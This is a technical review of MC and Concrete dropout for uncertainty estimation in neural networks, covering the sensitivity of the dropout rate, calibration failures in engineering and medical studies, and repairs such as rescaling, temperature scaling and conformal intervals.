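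The results of Mukhoti, Stenetorp and Gal (2018), in *On the Importance of Strong Baselines in Bayesian Deep Learning*, bear on the 2017 comparison, although they did not test learned rates. They examined four newer methods that had been trained to convergence. One had been compared with MC dropout trained for only 40 epochs, two had been compared only with that first method, and the fourth had been compared with different baselines trained for 40 epochs. They retrained fixed-rate dropout for 4,000 epochs on the same nine datasets, choosing τ and the rate by Bayesian optimisation in one version and by a grid search on a validation set of 20% of the training data in the other. On the energy data, the log likelihood rose from −1.99 with 40 epochs to −1.72 with longer training and −1.21 with the grid search.

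The grid search raised the log likelihood by 0.54 on the naval data, 0.51 on energy, 0.17 on the robot arm and 0.13 on yacht, and by no more than 0.04 on the other five. The first four are also the only datasets on which learned rates had won in 2017. The choice of settings matters most on these datasets, so part of the 2017 advantage may reflect how well Gal and colleagues had tuned the baseline. The figures can't be compared directly with those from 2017, because Mukhoti and colleagues used one hidden layer instead of two. They also searched over τ and the rate together, so the gains can't be attributed to the rate alone.

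Tegho, Budzianowski and Gašić (2017) made the oldest and cleanest of the later comparisons in *Uncertainty Estimates for Efficient Neural Network-based Dialogue Policy Optimisation*. They trained a program to help simulated users find a restaurant. It chose among 14 actions with a network that estimated the long-term value of each. They trained the same network with fixed dropout and with Concrete dropout, using a single random pass to choose each action, and averaged three runs of up to 4,000 dialogues. Neither version learned faster than the standard network, which explores by making occasional random choices, and learning the dropout rate did not improve efficiency.

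When Tegho and colleagues raised the error rate in the simulated user's input from 15% in training to 45% in testing, both dropout versions again fell well behind the best methods. They tested one task with three runs and do not state the fixed dropout rate. Still, the result agrees with Osband and colleagues' objection that better dropout rates cannot repair value estimates trained on squared error.

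### How much does the rate matter?

If the rate hardly mattered, learning it would bring little benefit. Studies of fixed-rate MC dropout disagree about this.

Several studies found a narrow range of good rates. In the astronomical study, accuracy clearly peaked at rates between 8% and 18%. *Adaptive Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search for Robust Reasoning* (2026) varied the rate from 1% to 20% in models that score the steps of a mathematical argument. One model worked best at about 10% and another at about 7%. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) searched over three rates for language models that answer mathematics questions, and the best rate varied with both the model and the question set. For four of the five models, the best rate was higher on a harder set of questions than on two easier sets. Each search used only 100 examples, so chance may explain some of these differences,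 but the chosen rates generally worked well on new questions too.

The strongest evidence that results are sensitive to the dropout rate comes from *Practical Deep Learning with Bayesian Principles* (2019). A rate of 0.1 was best for every network tested on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, the same rate already performed badly, and the final experiments used 0.05.

Other studies found that the dropout rate had little effect. *Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) trained ten networks at each rate on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and the quality of the uncertainty estimates barely changed for rates up to 0.7. Rates of 0.2 to 0.3 generally worked well. *How To Make Your Cell Tracker Say "I dunno!"* (2025), which tracks cells in microscope images, retrained its network at rates of 0.125, 0.25 and 0.5 and found no clear trend.

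### Why the studies disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from what the studies measured. In a single layer that divides its masked inputs by 1 − p, the standard deviation of the output is proportional to √(p/(1 − p)). Raising the dropout rate p from 5% to 30% with the weights fixed therefore multiplies every standard deviation by about 2.9. This would not change the measure used in the 2022 study, which depends only on the order of the predictions, from most to least certain. Coverage does depend on the size of the standard deviations. If intervals of two standard deviations contained the truth 95% of the time at a rate of 30%, they would contain it only about 52% of the time at 5%.

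A factor of 2.9 is also within one order of magnitude, so coverage could change a lot even though the uncertainties in *Uncertainty Quantification and Propagation for ACORN* are stable.

In the cell-tracking study, lower dropout rates gave a smaller calibration error after temperature scaling, but higher rates did better on sparsification, which measures how much accuracy improves when the program discards its most uncertain predictions. No single rate, learned or fixed, could therefore be best on both measures, and the Concrete dropout objective does not account for which one matters to the user.

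Networks with similar accuracy can also give different uncertainties. *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics* (2023) trained MC dropout networks on a small artificial problem. Training converged at around 500 epochs, and no overfitting appeared until 10,000. Yet maps of the uncertainty across the input space were highly inconsistent when the dropout rate, training time or network size changed. The loss depends on predictions at the training points, so it does little to constrain the uncertainty elsewhere. *Dropout Prediction Uncertainty Estimation Using Neuron Activation Strength* (2021) compared separately trained networks on the same examples and found that their uncertainties correlated less the further apart their dropout rates were.

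The position of the dropout layers also matters, because a good rate for one arrangement may be a poor choice for another, even in the same network. *Grounding Predictive Reliability through Masked Observability* (2026) tested two versions of a transformer, a network that uses attention to weigh its inputs against one another, on artificial data. One version applied dropout at eight kinds of site, and the other left out the two that act on the attention weights. The paper used a validation set to choose a rate of 0.05, 0.10 or 0.20 for each version, and the chosen rates differed in 22 of 45 cases. In the default setting, leaving out the attention sites raised the error against one target variance from 0.81 to 1.01 and lowered it against another from 1.19 to 0.73.

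Concrete dropout can adapt its rates to the layers it has, but it can't choose where to put those layers or which kind of error to reduce. *Rate-In* (2024) adjusts a trained network's dropout rates at prediction time until each layer loses a certain amount of information, which the user has to set instead of the rates. On artificial data it gave narrower and steadier intervals than a constant rate of 0.10, and its final rates did not depend on the initial ones.

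Learning the dropout rate should help most on problems where small changes in the rate hurt performance most, such as ImageNet. The direct comparisons between learned and fixed rates did not include such a problem. The largest problem they included was CamVid, where the fixed rate of 0.2 was already well chosen.

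## Where are the uncertainty estimates poorly calibrated, and can they be repaired?

Learning the dropout rates does not by itself produce calibrated uncertainty. In a 2026 study of engineering problems, 95% intervals from Concrete dropout contained the true value only about half the time on two of three datasets. Rescaling the intervals on held-out data corrected most of this error for inputs similar to the training data, but was less reliable for unfamiliar inputs. Most other evidence comes from networks with a fixed dropout rate and applies only partly to Concrete dropout, because a learned rate can end up better or worse than the fixed one.

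### Intervals that are too narrow

*Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* tested networks that replace slow simulations of air flow over cars, air flow around wing sections, and the deformation of a car body in a crash. The dropout networks learned their dropout rates, starting from 0.05, with a relaxation temperature of 0.1.

The car-aerodynamics networks were trained on 3,252 fastbacks, cars whose roofs slope down to the rear, and predicted pressure and friction across the surfaces of 100 new ones. The study compared Concrete dropout with a deep ensemble (a set of networks trained from different random starts) and a network that ends in a Gaussian process.

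| | Concrete dropout | Deep ensemble | Gaussian process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of 95% intervals | 51.1% | 68.1% | 90.0% |
| Coverage after rescaling | 94.8% | 95.4% | 94.9% |
| Typical error / stated standard deviation | 4.27 | 3.05 | 1.25 |
| Rank correlation of uncertainty and error | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| Networks trained | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Evaluations per prediction | 20 | 5 | 1 |

The third row is the root mean square of the errors after dividing each by its stated standard deviation, and should be 1. The rank correlation would be 1 if sorting the surface points by uncertainty and by error gave the same order. Retraining the dropout network from two other random starts barely changed the results.

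The Gaussian process has the best raw coverage mainly because its intervals include a learned variance for the errors that remain after training. Its epistemic standard deviation was only about a tenth of the total, and less than a third of the dropout network's. The dropout and ensemble intervals include no variance for remaining errors, since they leave out the noise variance 1/τ that MC dropout adds. A simulation gives the same answer every time, so there is no measurement noise, but a network still misses some details in all of its random passes. The 51% therefore shows that the spread between passes is a poor interval on its own, and a complete MC dropout interval would have been wider.

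The car-crash networks' uncertainty estimates were also too small. The study trained the networks on 135 simulations and tested them on seven others, at 185 points where engineers measure how far the structure intrudes on the driver and passenger. The typical error was 30.5 mm, but the average predicted standard deviation was 10.1 mm, and the 95% intervals contained only 46.4% of the true values.

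For wing sections, the uncertainty was almost the right size, with a ratio of 1.18, but the dropout network's average error was more than twice that of a network without dropout (0.181 against 0.082).

### A comparison with the opposite result

*Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* also learned its dropout rates, but its intervals were wide enough to contain every true value. The study simulated a steel bumper beam hitting a barrier and tracked one point on the front of the beam over 101 time steps. It compared the dropout network with an ensemble of ten networks that had the same architecture without the 25 dropout layers. It trained both methods on the same 85 simulations and tested them on five others.

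| | Concrete dropout | Ensemble of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage of ±2 standard deviations | 100% | 42.2% |
| Average width of the band | about 14 mm | 7.7 mm |
| Prediction error | 4.50% | 2.89% |
| Training time | 2.6 hours on a T4 processor | about 10 hours on a faster A100 |
| Passes per prediction | 50 | 10 |

The ensemble was overconfident because most of its members made the same mistake. Nine of the ten networks had nearly identical test errors of about 2.5%. In two of the five test simulations, the uncertainty band was only 2.4 and 3.7 mm wide and contained the true value at 5% and 6% of the time steps. In the other three, the band was 10 to 11 mm wide and contained the true value at 65% to 67% of the time steps. The study attributes the wider bands to the tenth network, which had trained badly. Extrapolation may also have contributed, since the listed thickness of one steel part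 is above the stated design range only in these three simulations.

The table probably understates the ensemble's accuracy, because the 2.89% is the average error of the ten separate networks. Averaging their predictions before computing this error can't raise it and usually lowers it.

The 100% coverage is weaker evidence than the 505 test time steps suggest, because neighbouring points on a smooth curve tend to be inside or outside the band together. The test therefore has only five independent cases, one per curve. If each band had only a 55% chance of containing its whole curve, all five would still do so about one time in twenty. A calibrated band of two standard deviations should miss about 5% of points, so these bands may be too wide, but five curves are too few to tell.

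Neither study tested the full Concrete dropout objective. Both omit the factor K and the weight term that depends on p, and instead use ordinary weight decay, which has the same strength at every dropout rate. The entropy coefficient is fixed at 0.0001 in the three-problem study and 0.001 in the bumper study, so it does not shrink as the dataset grows. The bumper study measures fit by relative error, which isn't a Gaussian log likelihood and so has no corresponding noise precision.

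The tenfold difference in the entropy coefficient may help explain why the bumper intervals were wide and the car-crash intervals were narrow. But some of the car-crash network's dropout rates rose close to 0.5 anyway, so the coefficient can't fully explain the difference. The problems also differ in difficulty, since the car body has 33 variable thicknesses and the bumper beam has two.

### Under-confidence

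MC dropout can also make a model underconfident. In *Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty and Entropy-Thresholded Selective Prediction*, Sharma (2026) trained two types of network, with a fixed dropout rate of 0.3, to classify brain scans as showing one of three kinds of tumour or none. Both were about 96% accurate, but their confidence was lower, and their expected calibration errors were 0.070 and 0.074.

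The under-confidence is more likely to come from label smoothing, a training method that lowers the target probability of the correct class, than from dropout at prediction time. Sharma's settings lowered the target from 1 to 0.925. A network that matched this target and was right 96% of the time would be under-confident by about 4 percentage points, roughly half of the observed gap. Dropout was probably not the main cause, since the errors were almost as large with it off, at 0.066 and 0.072.

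In *Confidence is Not Reliability*, Wong, Sarikaya and colleagues (2026) found a larger case of under-confidence when they used a pretrained network to outline brain tumours in scans of 126 patients. They applied dropout only during prediction, at a fixed rate of 0.2. The network's calibration error was between 0.138 and 0.232 for the three tumour regions, and its probabilities were too low in each region. Because the network's weights had not adjusted to this dropout, the result is weak evidence about networks that learn their dropout rates.

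*Comparative study of ensemble-based uncertainty quantification methods for neural network interatomic potentials* used a fixed dropout rate of 0.1 and found that, on familiar carbon structures, average standard deviations matched or exceeded the average absolute error. It describes these estimates as conservative. But for Gaussian errors, the standard deviation should be about 1.25 times the average absolute error, so estimates that only match the error are slightly too small, and those a little above it may be correct.

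### Good ranking with the wrong scale

An uncertainty estimate can be the wrong size and still identify the worst predictions. In the car-aerodynamics test, the dropout network's errors were more than four times as large as its standard deviations implied, but its uncertainty had a rank correlation of 0.56 with the error, similar to the ensemble's. The uncertainty was high at the rear edge of the roof, where the largest pressure errors occurred. An engineer could use a map of this uncertainty to decide where to check the prediction, but not to state a 95% interval.

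Sharma's classifiers show how useful ranking scans by uncertainty can be. Withholding the most uncertain 5% of scans raised accuracy on the rest from about 96% to 98%, so that 5% contained about half of all the errors. A hospital could send those scans to a radiologist without knowing whether predictions made with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time.

A good ranking score can also hide a serious failure. Wong and colleagues measured ranking by the AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong voxel (a small cube of the scan) has higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen correct one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They tested the pretrained network and one trained with dropout at the same fixed rate of 0.2, and both scored about 0.98.

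Yet the network trained with dropout gave almost no uncertainty in the enhancing tumour, which doctors use to judge the response to treatment. The uncertainty there was as low for patients with badly drawn outlines as for those with good ones. The AUROC did not reflect this because most voxels are healthy tissue or empty background, which are easy to classify with confidence. Ranking errors above these voxels by uncertainty is enough for a high score.

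Wong and colleagues report a calibration error of 0.915 for this region, but that number conflicts with their other results:

1. The predicted and true regions had a Dice score of 0.714, a measure of overlap. This means that about 55% of the voxels in either region were in both.
2. If the network marks voxels with a probability above 0.5, each of those shared voxels can add at most 0.5 to the average gap between probability and truth.
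3. Even if the network were completely wrong about the other 45%, the calibration error could not be much above 0.45 + 0.55 × 0.5 ≈ 0.72.

The reliability plot also suggests that the 0.915 may come from a mistake in the calculation. About 40% of voxels in the plot were tumour whatever the predicted probability, so the gap between the predicted and observed rates can be at most 0.6. The network still appears overconfident in this region, because its uncertainty stayed low when its outlines were wrong.

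### Too little added uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs

A model's uncertainty should rise when its inputs are unlike its training data, and at least as fast as its errors do. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* took the networks trained on fastbacks and tested them on estate cars, whose rear ends have a very different shape. The uncertainty never rose as fast as the errors. The table shows how much the pressure error and its standard deviation grew, and how well the average uncertainty over the whole car separated estates from fastbacks.

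| Method | Growth in error | Growth in standard deviation | AUROC for detecting estates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete dropout | 18% | 3% | 0.65 |
| Deep ensemble | 35% | 11% | 0.88 |
| Gaussian process | 24% | 4% | 0.72 |

The ensemble was best at recognising estates as unfamiliar, although its errors also grew most. Notchbacks are closer in shape to fastbacks than estates are, and no method could reliably tell notchbacks from fastbacks. The dropout network's AUROC for notchbacks was 0.45, slightly below chance.

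The wing-section test changed the wing's angle instead of its shape. The networks trained on angles from about −2.5 to 12.5 degrees and predicted the flow up to 2.5 degrees beyond either end. After the study rescaled the uncertainty to match the errors within the training range, the typical error outside that range was 2.0 times the standard deviation for Concrete dropout and 4.7 times for the Gaussian process. Concrete dropout deteriorated less partly because it already fitted the training angles poorly.

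A case can be difficult to predict even within the training range. All seven car-crash test designs were within the range of thicknesses used in training, but in two of the tests the structure sprang back strongly after impact. The dropout network's errors in these two were 1.77 times as large as in the other five, but its uncertainty was 11% lower.

In the study of interatomic potentials, uncertainty could even fall as errors grew. Its networks predicted the energy of carbon crystals stretched and compressed far beyond the training data. Uncertainty rose at first, then levelled off or declined. The same happened with three other ways of building an ensemble, and uncertainty also levelled off in a network with a different architecture. One suspected cause was the tanh non-linearity, which flattens out for large inputs. The last layer's outputs were at their limits under extreme compression,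 but this was also true for crystals like those in the training data, so the explanation is incomplete.

These networks had a fixed dropout rate, but learning it would not directly solve the problem, because a learned rate can't rise only where data are missing. The weights would have to produce the extra uncertainty there, and Foong and colleagues' results suggest that training may not find such weights. *Confidence-Uncertainty Boundary Calibration for Bayesian Deep Learning in Medical Image Analysis* (Xu, Arias-Londoño and Godino-Llorente, 2026) cites further evidence that MC dropout often gives nearly uniform uncertainty across the input space.

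Some apparent failures on unfamiliar data may come from a badly chosen dropout rate. *Quantifying Out-of-Training Uncertainty of Neural-Network based Turbulence Closures* (Grogan, Dhulipala and colleagues, 2025) tested small networks that predict properties of turbulent flow. The networks were trained on part of the input range and tested on all of it. Miscalibration was measured as the area between stated and observed coverage, which ranges from 0 (perfect calibration) to 0.5. In two tests, MC dropout scored 0.485 and 0.439, while an ensemble of 40 networks scored 0.138 and 0.116.

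However, Grogan and colleagues give the fixed dropout rate as 0.1%. With 40 hidden units, about 96% of passes would leave every unit on and give the same prediction. The comparison shows that a rate this low produces almost no uncertainty, but it is little evidence of how MC dropout would perform at a sensible rate. Concrete dropout could help if its objective favoured a higher rate.

Ensembles are not always better on shifted data. *Localising Dropout Variance in Twin Networks* (Doyle, 2025) tested networks that estimate how much a treatment would help each person. Their first layers, called the encoder, process the person's data, and separate layers then predict the outcomes with and without treatment. The dropout rate was fixed at 0.2. The table shows the rank correlation between uncertainty and error on three artificial datasets.

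| Shift between training and test data | Dropout in all layers | Dropout in the encoder only | Ensemble of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.83 |
| Moderate | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.04 |
| Mild | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.04 |

Under the strong shift, the five networks probably learned different functions where data were scarce, so their disagreement was informative. Doyle suggests that under the weaker shifts they converged to almost the same solution, as the bumper ensemble did. Dropout still produced some variation because its masks stay random however similar the trained networks are.

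### Rescaling the standard deviation

The simplest repair for regression multiplies every standard deviation by one number, s, which the user fits on held-out data. For errors e and stated standard deviations σ,

s = √(average of e²/σ²)

Suppose five held-out predictions give these results in millimetres:

| Error e | Standard deviation σ | e²/σ² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| −2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 9 |
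| −6 | 2 | 9 |
| 0 | 4 | 0 |

The last column averages 4, so s = 2. A new prediction of 50 mm with a standard deviation of 1.5 mm has a 95% interval from 47.1 to 52.9 mm. Doubling the standard deviation to 3 mm widens the interval to 44.1 to 55.9 mm and leaves the prediction unchanged. A real calibration needs many more than five cases, since here the two largest ratios account for almost all of the result.

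In the car-aerodynamics test, each of the four outputs had its own scaling factor, fitted on 100 reserved fastbacks. For Concrete dropout, these factors were between 3.6 and 5.0, and they raised coverage on new fastbacks from 51.1% to 94.8%. In the car-crash test, each time step had its own factor, fitted on only eight simulations. Coverage at the measuring points rose from 46.4% to 98.1%, which is slightly too high, and the average standard deviation grew from 10.1 to 31.9 mm.

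Adding a constant variance instead fits the theory of MC dropout better, because it supplies the missing 1/τ. In the example, the squared errors average 10 and the variances average 5.2, so the constant is 4.8. The new prediction would have a standard deviation of √(1.5² + 4.8) = 2.7 mm instead of 3.0.

The two repairs differ most when all passes agree, because multiplication then leaves an interval of zero width, while the added constant keeps the width above zero. Multiplication also makes the result hard to interpret as epistemic uncertainty, since the factor has to account for every source of error.

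### Temperature scaling

Classifiers need a different repair because they produce probabilities. Temperature scaling divides the logits by the number T that gives the highest likelihood on held-out data. With two classes and logits of 2 and 0, the probability of the first class is 0.88. Dividing the logits by T = 0.62 raises it to 0.96, and dividing them by T = 2 lowers it to 0.73.

Sharma found an average temperature T of 0.62, below 1 because the classifiers were under-confident. Temperature scaling reduced the calibration error from 0.066 to 0.020 for one type of network and from 0.072 to 0.016 for the other.

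These figures apply to a single pass with dropout off, so they don't show that the same T would calibrate the average of many random passes. The calibration error was slightly higher with averaging than without it, although Sharma suggests that averaging can restore calibration by itself. Someone using MC dropout should fit T to the averaged probabilities that the model will output.

A single temperature T applies the same correction to every input, but a model that is overconfident on one class and under-confident on another may need corrections in opposite directions. Xu and colleagues propose two temperatures for different combinations of confidence and uncertainty, and report better calibration on three medical imaging tasks. Their networks learn a separate variance for each weight, so the result may not carry over to dropout.

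### Conformal adjustment

Conformal adjustment chooses the width of the intervals by counting, without assuming that the errors are Gaussian. A common version works as follows:

1. For each of n held-out cases, divide the absolute error by the stated standard deviation.
2. Sort these ratios from smallest to largest.
3. For 95% intervals, take the ratio at position 0.95 × (n + 1), rounded up, and call it r.
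4. For a new input, report the prediction plus or minus r standard deviations.

With 99 held-out cases, r is the 95th smallest ratio. If the new case comes from the same source as the others, its ratio is equally likely to fall at any of the 100 positions in the combined order, so it has at least a 95% chance of being no larger than r. This holds however poor the original uncertainty estimates are, although poor estimates make the intervals wider than necessary. A 95% interval requires at least 19 held-out cases.

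Doyle applied a conformal adjustment to MC dropout with a fixed rate of 0.2. The calibration error of the intervals fell from 0.104 to 0.005 on the dataset with the strong shift and from 0.130 to 0.022 on the one with the mild shift. Doyle fitted the adjustment on a held-out part of the data, so the results do not measure its performance after a further shift. Neither of the 2026 studies with learned rates tested conformal adjustment, but the method does not depend on how the dropout rates were obtained.

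### What these repairs cannot correct

Multiplying every standard deviation by the same number leaves their order unchanged, so a model that is most certain about its worst predictions will still be most certain about them. The conformal method above has the same limit because it also uses one multiplier. Temperature scaling keeps the order of confidence when there are two classes. With more classes it can change the order somewhat, but it isn't designed to improve it.

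Improving the ranking requires a different uncertainty score. One option, shown in Doyle's table, is to leave dropout on only in the encoder. This raised the correlation with error under the strong and moderate shifts but lowered it slightly under the mild one. It requires no retraining, so a user can test it on an existing model.

A single factor also can't make uncertainty grow faster on unfamiliar data, because it scales every uncertainty estimate equally. How much this matters depends on the shift. Scaled by the factors from fastbacks, the Concrete dropout intervals still covered 92.9% of the values for estate cars, close to the 95% target. For wings at unfamiliar angles, the same kind of correction left standard deviations about half as large as they should have been.

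The conformal guarantee also depends on new cases coming from the same source as the calibration cases, and a new type of car or a different hospital's scanner breaks that condition. Even when the condition holds, the guarantee applies only to the average over all cases. Intervals with 95% coverage overall could cover 99% of easy cases and 60% of a small group of difficult ones.

Uncertainty estimates that are calibrated at each point may not be calibrated for a total, such as the drag on a car, which sums the forces over its surface. If the errors at different points were independent, most of them would cancel. Calculating the drag separately for each random pass accounts for errors that occur together. In the car-aerodynamics test, this made the average standard deviation of the drag only about 1.1 times larger than assuming independence did for Concrete dropout, compared with 15 to 22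 times for the ensemble. The dropout passes therefore differed at individual points but gave nearly the same total drag. Neither method's drag uncertainty was consistently related to the actual drag error, and the spread would not reveal an error shared by all passes.

### Checks before relying on the uncertainty

1. Keep separate data for choosing the model, fitting the correction and testing it. Divide the data by patient, car or simulation, because neighbouring voxels and time steps are not independent. Sharma found that nearly half of the brain scans had a near-duplicate in the dataset. An earlier version of the project, which divided the images at random, had reported an accuracy of 98.9% instead of 96%.

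2. Measure coverage together with interval width and prediction error. With 100 independent test cases and a true coverage of 95%, the measured value typically varies by about 2 percentage points by chance. With five, it varies by about 10.

3. Compare the rescaled intervals with intervals of constant width fitted to the same held-out errors. If the constant ones score as well on negative log likelihood, the variation in the dropout uncertainty is adding nothing useful.

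4. Remove the most uncertain predictions and see how much the error on the rest falls. This tests the ranking directly, which coverage does not.

5. Repeat the tests on the groups that matter most, such as one tumour region or the most violent crashes, and on data with the kind of shift expected in use. Divide the growth in uncertainty by the growth in error, both relative to familiar data. A value below 1 means that the intervals become too narrow if they were correct before.

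6. Increase the number of passes until the results stop changing. If the outputs are roughly Gaussian, a standard deviation from 20 passes has a random error of about 16%, and one from 50 passes about 10%. On one wing section, going from 5 to 40 passes raised the rank correlation between uncertainty and error from 0.57 to 0.66.

7. Plot the learned dropout rates during training. In the car-crash test, the most accurate version of the network came from epoch 30 of 200, when the rates were still changing. A version chosen only for its accuracy may therefore have rates that have not settled, and any correction has to be fitted again if training continues.
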